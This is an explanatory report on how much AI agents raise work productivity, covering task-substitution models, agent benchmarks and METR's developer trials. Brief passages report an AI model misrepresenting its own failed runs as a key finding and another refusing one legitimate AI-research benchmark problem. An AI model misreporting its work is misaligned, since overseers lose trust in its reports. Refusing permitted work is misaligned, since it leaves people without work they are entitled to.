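At s = 0, going from a 4x agent to a 100x agent raises the gain only from 1.6x to 1.98x, and an infinitely fast agent would bring it to 2x, because the other half of the job is a bottleneck. At s = 0.5 the ceiling is 4x. At s = 1 and above there is no ceiling, because she can keep adding value by producing more of what AI speeds up.

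When s is below 1, people spend less time on the work that AI speeds up. A developer whose agent writes code 100x as fast may code for less than an hour a day, because documents and meetings now limit how much she gets done. She can work out s from the speedup and the change in how much of her day she spends coding. If coding became 4x as fast and fell from half of her day to a third, s is 0.5. If it grew to 80% of her day instead, s is 2.

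Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up substitutes, because he uses it for fact-checking, literature reviews and charts that he would otherwise have skipped. He also warns against relying on one elasticity when the speedup is large, and recommends tracing the whole demand curve instead, because the elasticity may change as the price falls. For example, few people would replace steel with gold at today's price, but many would if gold cost almost nothing.

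### Hulten's approximation and when it fails

Economists often use a shortcut that doesn't require knowing s. It comes from a 1978 result by Charles Hulten, and for a single group of tasks it reads:

ln U ≈ b × ln g

For small gains, ln U, the natural logarithm of U, is nearly the percentage gain. If AI makes 10% of someone's work 5% faster, the approximation gives a gain of about 0.5%, as would any value of s from 0 to 2. The approximation works because a small speedup gives people little reason to rearrange their time, and any small rearrangement hardly affects the total.

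The shortcut is inaccurate for large speedups unless s is 1. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that it assumes people do 1% more of a task when it takes 1% less time, so the total time they spend on it stays the same. For the half-job with a 100x agent, the shortcut gives 10x, but the CES formula gives 3.3x at s = 0.5 and 1.98x at s = 0. The shortcut underestimates the gain from Cadillac tasks. Their share of the old day is about zero, so it gives no gain, though the developer with the five tools did gain something.

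Anyone using the shortcut also has to know whether the time share dates from before or after people got AI. Cunningham calculates both for a 5x speedup on tasks that take up 10% of working time:

| Elasticity (s) | Gain if the 10% is the share before AI | Gain if the 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

So making a tenth of the work five times as fast can produce a gain of anywhere from 9% to 40%. If tasks are substitutes, the share of work measured after AI arrived includes the extra work people took on because it took less time, while with complements the share has already shrunk. A well-known estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 17%, which the section on usage logs examines, assumes an elasticity of 1. The amount of code an AI laboratory produces raises a similar problem, because a laboratory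 that writes several times as much code has probably also changed what it writes code for.

### Weak links

If s is below 1, the gain for a firm or an economy has a ceiling too. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that limit total output "weak links". In their model of the US economy, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if output from some tasks is unlimited, because the scarcest task still limits it.

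They set s at 0.3, based on research on how easily machines replace workers, which they argue gives an upper limit for s. A review of that research suggests a mean of 0.3, and recent studies find between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing were a good substitute for other things, firms would have spent a larger share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

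On these assumptions, even extensive automation raises GDP surprisingly little. Software is about 2% of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2% if s were 0.5 and by less if s were 0.3. Half of all paid work accounts for about a third of GDP, and if AI did that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by 18%.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones making the same argument from history. A desk computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

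The evidence is weaker for a single person's working day, because those estimates of s describe machines and workers across whole industries. Among a developer's old tasks, the slow ones probably do limit the gain from speeding up the others. The extra tasks that AI makes quick are more likely to replace something else she might have done. Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity and Cunningham's guess about substitutes could therefore both be right, the first for her old tasks and the second for the extra ones.

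### What happens when people move to the bottleneck

The 18% also depends on what workers do after AI takes over their jobs. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all the other tasks fixed, so these workers add nothing elsewhere. Under that assumption, the gain for the half-job with a 100x agent and s = 0.5 is 1.98x. If the developer moves her spare hours into documents and meetings, the gain is 3.3x. With s = 0, she gains nothing if she keeps coding for four hours a day, because the extra code is worthless without documents to match. If she moves her time, she gets close to 2x.

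The same change has a large effect on the economy-wide figure. If all the resources AI freed up moved into the remaining two-thirds of the economy and were as productive there as those already in use, output at s = 0.3 would rise by about 78% instead of 18%. That is optimistic, since a programmer can't become an electrician in a month and some of the remaining work needs equipment as well as people. Still, much of the difference between pessimistic and hopeful forecasts may depend on how quickly people can change jobs.

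Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) treats the speed at which workers move to tasks AI can't yet do as a central question. The faster they move, the sooner those tasks get done and the less they hold back the rest. Within a firm, the move may be as simple as asking developers to spend the time they save reviewing colleagues' code. A firm can check its work records to see whether this happens.

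Automating a bottleneck task also eases the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The figure depends on an AI model's estimates of which tasks firms had automated by each decade, and it drops to 57% if s is 0.1. But the weak links explain why automating new tasks matters, since the tasks not yet automated limit the gains from improving existing machines.

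### When quality multiplies

So far we have considered only time, but the O-ring theory is about quality. The economist Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* that if a product needs many steps and each must go well, their qualities multiply, much as success rates do when an agent works through a chain of steps.

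*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. If a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can put more care into strategy. The work left to her may be what determines the quality of the service.

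Suppose a job has four equal tasks, and its quality is the product of the quality of each task. Set the quality of each task at 1 when a worker does all four herself, and assume quality rises in proportion to the time she spends. If a machine takes one task, she has a third more time for each of the others, and their combined quality rises to 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or 2.37. The machine is therefore worth using once it does its task at 42% of her quality. If it takes two tasks, she has twice as long for each of the other two, and their combined quality is 4. If the machine does its two tasks half as well as she did, the quality of the whole job is unchanged, at 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.

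An agent can therefore help even if it does its part worse than the person did. As the machine's quality improves gradually, the number of tasks she should hand over rises in steps. She should hand over none below 42% quality, one between 42% and 59%, and two above 59%. Whether to automate one task depends on which others are already automated, so Gans and Goldfarb think firms may need to adopt several tools together or none.

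These multiples aren't forecasts. In this model, doubling the time on all four tasks makes the result sixteen times as good, which few real jobs would allow, and the model leaves out the cost of the machine. The comparison between jobs still applies to real work. Two jobs in which AI can do the same share of tasks may gain very different amounts, depending on whether the freed time improves the rest of the work. If another hour on the remaining tasks adds nothing, as when a form is either filled in correctly or not, the focus mechanism produces no gain.

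*Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them themselves to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because nobody then needs the practice.

All of these calculations assume that the tasks in a job are fixed, but firms can change them. In Demirer and colleagues' theory of chaining, a firm decides only where to use AI in the short run, but in the long run it also decides which tasks belong to which job. A broad job needs a worker with more skills, who costs more. Splitting it up requires people to hand work over, which takes time. AI reduces the skill some tasks require, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it may also make handovers easier, which favours narrow jobs. The theory doesn't settle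 which effect is larger. A developer could spend less time in meetings because she now does work that used to need three people, or more time because three people now each supervise part of it.

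## Tests of agents on complete work assignments

Calculating a speedup requires a success rate, and several of the rates used so far were invented. Researchers measure actual success rates by giving an agent an assignment that someone once paid a professional to do, comparing the agent's work with the professional's, and counting how often the agent's is good enough. GDPval does this with assignments that take an expert about seven hours. Other tests use longer projects or the everyday work of one office.

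### Freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there, and paid them $15 to $200 for each sample of a past job. Each sample included a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the finished product. The freelancers also reported how long the job had taken and what it had cost. From 550 samples, plus some work found elsewhere, the researchers kept 240 projects, including games, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours.

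The agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver the finished product. Three people then compare its version with the professional's. The project counts as a success if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and that it meets the brief as well as the professional's does. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

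When the index came out in October 2025, Manus, the best of six agents, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although GDPval's graders had judged its work at least as good as an expert's 39% of the time. GDPval's tasks are shorter and lean towards documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the freelance projects call for video, sound or 3D models. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

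This table converts those rates into speedups for the median project, assuming a person redoes every failed project by hand. The hour allowed for instructing the agent and checking its work is a guess.

| Agent | Success rate | Speedup if instructing and checking took no time | Speedup if they took one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 1.03x | 0.94x |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | 1.27x | 1.14x |
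| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 1.7x | 1.48x |

An agent that matches a professional on 40% of projects gives less than a 2x speedup to someone who assigns it every project. The gain could be smaller if the agent succeeds mostly on small jobs, as Manus did. The 2.5% of projects on which Manus succeeded made up only 1.2% of the total price of the work.

Fable 5.2's lead may also matter less in ordinary use than the doubling suggests, because the freelance projects are mostly long. In a review of the model, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks but thinks most people will not find it appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for everyday purposes.

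Mazeika and colleagues report that the 2025 agents succeeded mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing, data retrieval and code for interactive charts. In about 400 evaluations, 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files and 15% were inconsistent from one file to the next. Some had more than one fault. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and in another project a house's appearance changed between views. Many failures came in architecture, games and websites, where an agent has to look at or play with its own product to find the mistakes. The list of successes comes from a small sample because the agents passed so few projects. An agent that scores 41.3% probably succeeds at many kinds of work that every agent failed at in 2025.

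The judging also deserves some caution, because the evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex. With two projects in five passing, many more of the verdicts will be close calls, so the judges' consistency matters more for the 2026 scores than it did at launch.

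### Everyday work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has run a similar test on its own staff's work. For *How close is AI to taking my job*, its researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that staff had done and that call for long planning, creativity and taste. The best agents of early 2026 failed all three.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version that covers five categories of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades the output against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means it would be fine to hand the task over to an agent. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest from the same two companies, met the employee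 standard. The six also included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that depend on judgment or on picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a chart with too much information. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

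A score of 65% doesn't mean that the agent saves 65% of the working time, since it may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take longest. By the strict definition, its success rate on these tasks is about zero, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. But a rejected draft can still save time. A person who noticed the mistake in the answer limit could correct it in a minute and rerun the experiment. If she read only the conclusions, she would miss the mistake, and it would add to the time spent on repairs later. Anyone can see that the cluttered chart is bad, but it is harder to fix, and a designer might well start again.

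Epoch also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. So the finding that no model met the standard applies to a list that already excluded a task a model could usually do. A test that keeps replacing solved tasks with harder ones could still produce scores below 100% while agents take over more of the office's work.

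### What a success rate leaves out

These tests provide little evidence of how long a client would take to check an agent's work. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the agent's work with the professional's finished version, which a client who needs the agent would not have. Putting 11.4 minutes into the speedup formula would give a ceiling of about 60x for the median project, which is far too high for anyone who has to judge the work without that comparison.

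As in GDPval, the agents receive fuller instructions than they would in most offices, because the freelancer who supplied each brief had already done the job, and Mazeika and colleagues asked for anything missing. However, an office worker can ask for missing information, and the index left out projects that required talking to the client.

The test also left out teamwork and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and judged 43 of them suitable, and the final projects cover 23. The team omitted back-end development, the programming behind a website that visitors never see, because evaluators could not easily judge it on the test's web platform. This probably lowers the scores, since coding is among the things agents do best. Leaving out clients and teammates probably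 raises them, since an agent that delivers a good drawing may still respond badly when a client changes their mind.

A different mix of work would change the average. GDPval draws its occupations from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because many tasks already can't justify the price of the strongest models, so a test of progress should concentrate on fields where those models will matter most. Their 206 tasks come from fields such as chip design, finance, law and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra led overall but did poorly at software engineering, so a software company that picked its agent from the overall ranking could choose badly. Their approach suits someone tracking the best models, but it would mislead someone estimating the gain for a whole economy because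 it deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

Success rates are also a poor guide to cost. Mazeika and colleagues calculate "autoflation", which is how much the total cost of the projects would fall if each went to the cheapest person or agent able to do it acceptably. The calculation leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed. Autoflation is therefore the most a client could save, and a client who can't tell in advance which projects an agent will fail at would save less.

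### Choosing experiments in AI research

In the tests above, the agent does the whole assignment, whereas *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of a researcher's job, deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. It contains eight AI research problems, each with a numerical score and no published solution. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret, but they describe a similar one that they did not use. The researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

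The person or model being tested only describes experiments in words. A coding agent, the same one for everyone, writes the programs and runs them on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The person or model then reads the agent's report before choosing the next experiment. Each attempt can use 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on their subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts tried each problem without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

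The main result compares the chip time that the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model is 2x as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3x as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15x to 4.37x. The interval is wide because the ratio varies greatly between problems. Opus 5.5 also refused to work on one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone barely changes the result. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, including the chip, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, most of which was presumably salary.

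The 2.3x figure leaves out human time, so it is not a speedup in the sense used so far. It matters most to a laboratory whose research is limited by a shortage of chips, because the laboratory could reach the same result in under half the chip time. If people's time is the constraint, it matters more that a model did the expert's part of the work at all.

Chip efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if improvements get harder to find as an attempt goes on. In that case, a model that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

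Some of the models' habits were worse than the experts'. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment, so it could count a chance result as an improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality. Most combined or adjusted known methods. None contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' entries, so the lack of invention may be due more to the problems than to AI.

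### Checkable and open-ended work

Every problem in TasteVal has a quick, reliable score, which few real research projects have. To test how much this helps the models, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four problems in which the models did not know how their work would be scored. Efficiency fell from 1.12x to 0.54x for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14x to 0.06x for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the comparison had seen their scores, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would do against experts working under the same conditions.

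Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable work and its performance on open-ended work. One reason to expect this is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show.

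Such a gap would affect productivity through both the success rate and the checking time. Suppose a person uses the same agent on two tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and does the work herself whenever the agent fails. On the first task, the agent succeeds 90% of the time and, with the help of an automatic test, she spends only fifteen minutes instructing it and reviewing its work, so the speedup is 8x. On the second, it succeeds 40% of the time and she needs two hours to decide whether the result is good, so the speedup is 1.25x.

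METR's latest tests support the idea that models are weaker at open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, though he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

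*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgment by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and counting how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human experts. The result is hard to interpret because 60% of 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the experts also found the task difficult. A reply in the discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong confirmed that the experts' agreement beat chance only after they had talked through their differences, which the models could not do.

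In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models roughly matched the broad directions of the published work but did far worse on the concrete approaches. The score measures how closely proposals resemble what researchers were about to do, so it would undervalue good original ideas and might overvalue bad ones that are fashionable.

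These results are good evidence that agents are currently worse at open-ended work, but much weaker evidence that the gap is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to give the same open-ended test to successive models and compare the trend with the one for checkable work. TasteVal comes closest, comparing two models with and without the scores. Without them, the older model kept 40% of its efficiency and the newer one 49%, which gives no sign that hiding the scores hurts newer models more, though two models and four problems are too few to settle the question.

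The Remote Labor Index is the strongest evidence against a growing gap. People judge every project by eye, because no program can check whether a client would accept a logo, an animation or an architectural drawing. Yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could reply that a freelance brief specifies what the client wants, so the agent never has to decide what is worth making. If so, the remaining gap may lie mainly in choosing the work, and people have usually done that before they delegate a task.

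## Randomised experiments with software developers

Tests like the Remote Labor Index measure how often an agent succeeds alone. To measure how much time AI saves a person, researchers have to time people at work, and they have done this most carefully with software developers. The early trials studied code-completion assistants. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with an early version of GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Everyone did the same task, but few programmers write such servers in their jobs, and the model's training data probably included many similar ones. Cui and colleagues studied developers at large companies and found the 26% rise in completed pull requests that Imas reports. Those developers did real work, but a developer can complete more pull requests just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

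### Slower with AI in early 2025

METR wanted a trial that used both real work and a fixed measure. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, it paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old, had over a million lines of code, and accepted only changes that met strict standards.

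Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, then a simulated coin toss decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they chose any tool or none, and otherwise even AI autocompletion was not allowed. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections reviewers asked for.

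Between February and June 2025, the developers in METR's experiment completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2% to 39% longer, so AI probably slowed these developers down, but by an uncertain amount. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI. The 19% estimate is lower because it corrects for the AI tasks happening to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts made before the tasks were randomly assigned.

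The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had cut it by 20%. That would have shortened a one-hour task to 48 minutes, but AI had lengthened it to about 71. The developers could judge time reasonably well in general, since their forecasts were a fairly good guide to which tasks would take longest. Outsiders did worse, although METR offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, 34 economists expected tasks to take 39% less time, and 54 machine learning experts expected 38% less.

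### Explanations and objections

METR considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and the rejected ones still took time to request and read. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw its changes away and did the work by hand. Three-quarters of the developers read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

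The developers also knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add. They were slowed down more on the kinds of task they had done before. On unfamiliar tasks, some found AI very useful, and one thought it had saved three hours on a tool they had never used. The projects' size and unwritten rules also made the work harder for the models. One developer explained that a model might treat a line of code as useless if it had no information about some odd old data the program still has to handle. METR has since found a similar problem with newer agents. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in a popular coding benchmark.

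In the formula for a single task, these developers had a low H, because they were fast by hand, a low p and a high o. That explains why AI didn't help them much, but not why they were slower with it, because they could have stopped using it. METR's fifth factor is that they overestimated how useful AI was and so kept using it on tasks where it slowed them down.

The evidence for each factor is weak, because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups. METR couldn't determine whether ten of the other possible factors contributed to the slowdown. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they had AI, so they may have been doing more work on each task, but those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain both why they kept using it and why they thought it was fast.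 METR found evidence against an unfamiliar editor causing the slowdown, as developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. Very few developers used AI on tasks where it wasn't allowed.

One of the 16 developers raised several objections after the results came out. The most serious was about task selection. The developer had held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and large, open-ended projects because small, tidy tasks seemed to suit the study better. Randomisation can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. The two-hour limit may also have mattered, since the possible speedup on short tasks is small. But METR points out that models tend to do better on small, well-defined tasks, so the overall effect of the limit is unclear.

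The participant also thought some of the lost time was avoidable. Models kept breaking the same style rules, which a saved set of instructions could have prevented. In everyday work, though less during the trial, the developer would start a prompt, look at social media and come back long after the model had finished. By the time the results appeared, models had improved so much that the developer could believe there had been a slowdown a few months earlier, but not that there still was one. METR's estimate for this person alone was compatible with anything from a large slowdown to a substantial speedup, so we can't use it to check whether the developer was right.

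Some readers objected that hourly pay rewards slow work. METR had considered paying a bonus for each finished task, but thought it would tempt developers to split tasks up or lower their standards. The hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if it slowed developers more in one case than in the other.

### The repeat in late 2025

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to follow how AI's effect changed over time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Many developers were then beginning to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI.

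| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup | Range of speedups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

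METR reports these figures as changes in time, so the two later results, "-18%" and "-4%", are speedups. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, apparently because it treats -18% as a slowdown. The estimate had moved from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about posts that present the repeat as proof that AI makes developers 18% more productive. Both intervals from late 2025 include no effect, and METR doesn't trust the central estimates.

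The smaller gain for new developers is a little surprising, because if large, mature projects partly caused the first slowdown, people working on smaller and newer ones should have gained more. The returning developers may have had more practice with AI, or the two groups may have submitted different kinds of task. The difference could also be chance, because the intervals overlap almost completely.

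### Why METR calls the data unreliable

By late 2025 it had become hard to find developers who would do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, including people who had joined the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held some tasks back. One new developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another said that working without AI felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

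Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI speeds up by 1.04x, and the other four hours on two tasks that would each take twenty hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would take about 77 hours, so her gain on new tasks is 1.9x. If she submits only the first kind of task, the trial will measure only 1.04x.

This doesn't mean that AI nearly doubled her productivity, because she might never have done the two long tasks by hand. METR similarly notes that people who use agents choose different work, so differences in time may not match differences in value.

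Lower pay probably drove some developers away as well. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, and it can't separate the effect of the pay cut from that of developers' growing attachment to AI. Based on its interviews and surveys, it thinks the attachment to AI mattered more.

Even for tasks developers did submit, the recorded hours were sometimes doubtful, because some people worked on something else while an agent ran. Recording the whole running time under the agent's task makes AI look slower than it was. Some developers also said the finished work differed with AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

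METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the real speedup, though it notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. It considers its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from the same period, is more definite about the direction and describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration". The two statements are compatible, but the second relies largely on what developers told METR, and the first trial is the best reason to be careful with that kind of evidence.

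### How much the effect varied

If the missing tasks and developers are the ones that gain most from AI, those that remained should show signs of this. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for such signs in METR's released data. Overall, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. Those that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour took 12% less time, and the rest took 5% less. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even though they had misjudged its average effect in the first trial.

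TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer and found that the one who gained most saved about 25%. The model pulls each developer's result towards the average, which is sensible when there are few tasks per person but may understate the extremes. The analysis gives no confidence intervals. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference between the two groups of tasks, so the 12% is probably an overestimate.

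As a rough allowance for selection, TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the highest gains in the data. This raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose generous assumptions and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess, but it may still be too low. Some missing tasks could have had much larger gains than any that people submitted. For example, a task that falls from twenty hours to two takes 90% less time. Nobody timed the missing tasks, so there is no way to rule this out from the data.

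An average speedup of 2x would have halved the time developers spent on the trial's tasks, but the interval for new developers extends only to a 15% reduction. So in late 2025, developers were not doing the ordinary tasks they submitted at close to double speed. Claims of much larger gains at that time have to rest mostly on other tasks, other people or running several agents at once.

### Comparing two models instead

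In November 2026 METR tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training.

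People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8x as fast. Because the task is fixed, participants can't hold back work they would hate to do without AI. Counting only active human time also avoids some of the measurement problems caused by agents that run in the background.

The 1.8x compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were already 1.5x as fast at this task as people without AI, people with Fable 5 would be about 2.7x as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people to 0.84x, as AI did in early 2025, Fable 5 would bring them to only 1.5x. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so its results can't distinguish between these cases.

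The ratio also depends on where you measure it. As in TasteVal, a small lead in the final result can go with a large saving of time. Making a script run faster is also easy to check, because timing it shows at once whether a change helped. It would be wrong to expect 1.8x on a task like deciding which feature a product needs.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found a much smaller difference between models in everyday work. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of the 297 developers in the study who had been using it switched to Opus 4.8. Hua compared this group with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also found no significant rise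 in that share when developers moved to newer models on five other occasions.

Hua's study isn't a randomised trial, although the developers didn't choose when to lose the model. The larger problem is the outcome measure. Developers already merged more than 90% of their pull requests within a week before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, their authors merged 95% themselves and nobody else had approved 90% of them, so a merge mostly shows that the author was happy with the pull request.

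Hua also compared the number of pull requests that developers merged per week before and after they changed models. Those who switched merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. That count has no upper limit, so it is better evidence that a stronger model doesn't quickly lead to much more finished work. But the count would stay the same if developers with the better model finished as many pull requests in less time, or took on larger or harder ones, so the data don't fully support the paper's title.

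### What trials can still measure

Many firms now want to know whether a stronger model is worth its price to people who already use a weaker one, and METR's pilot answers that question. The same design could test other choices, such as whether to run one agent or several, or whether to check every step or only the last. Developers would have less reason to refuse to take part, since every group keeps its tools.

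Measuring the total gain from AI still requires some developers to work without it. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, as people may accept a day without AI more readily than months of doing half their tasks by hand. METR could also give everyone the same fixed task and let only some of them use AI. Nobody could then leave out the awkward tasks, but developers would no longer be doing their own work, and that realism was the main advantage of METR's first trial over the JavaScript server trial.

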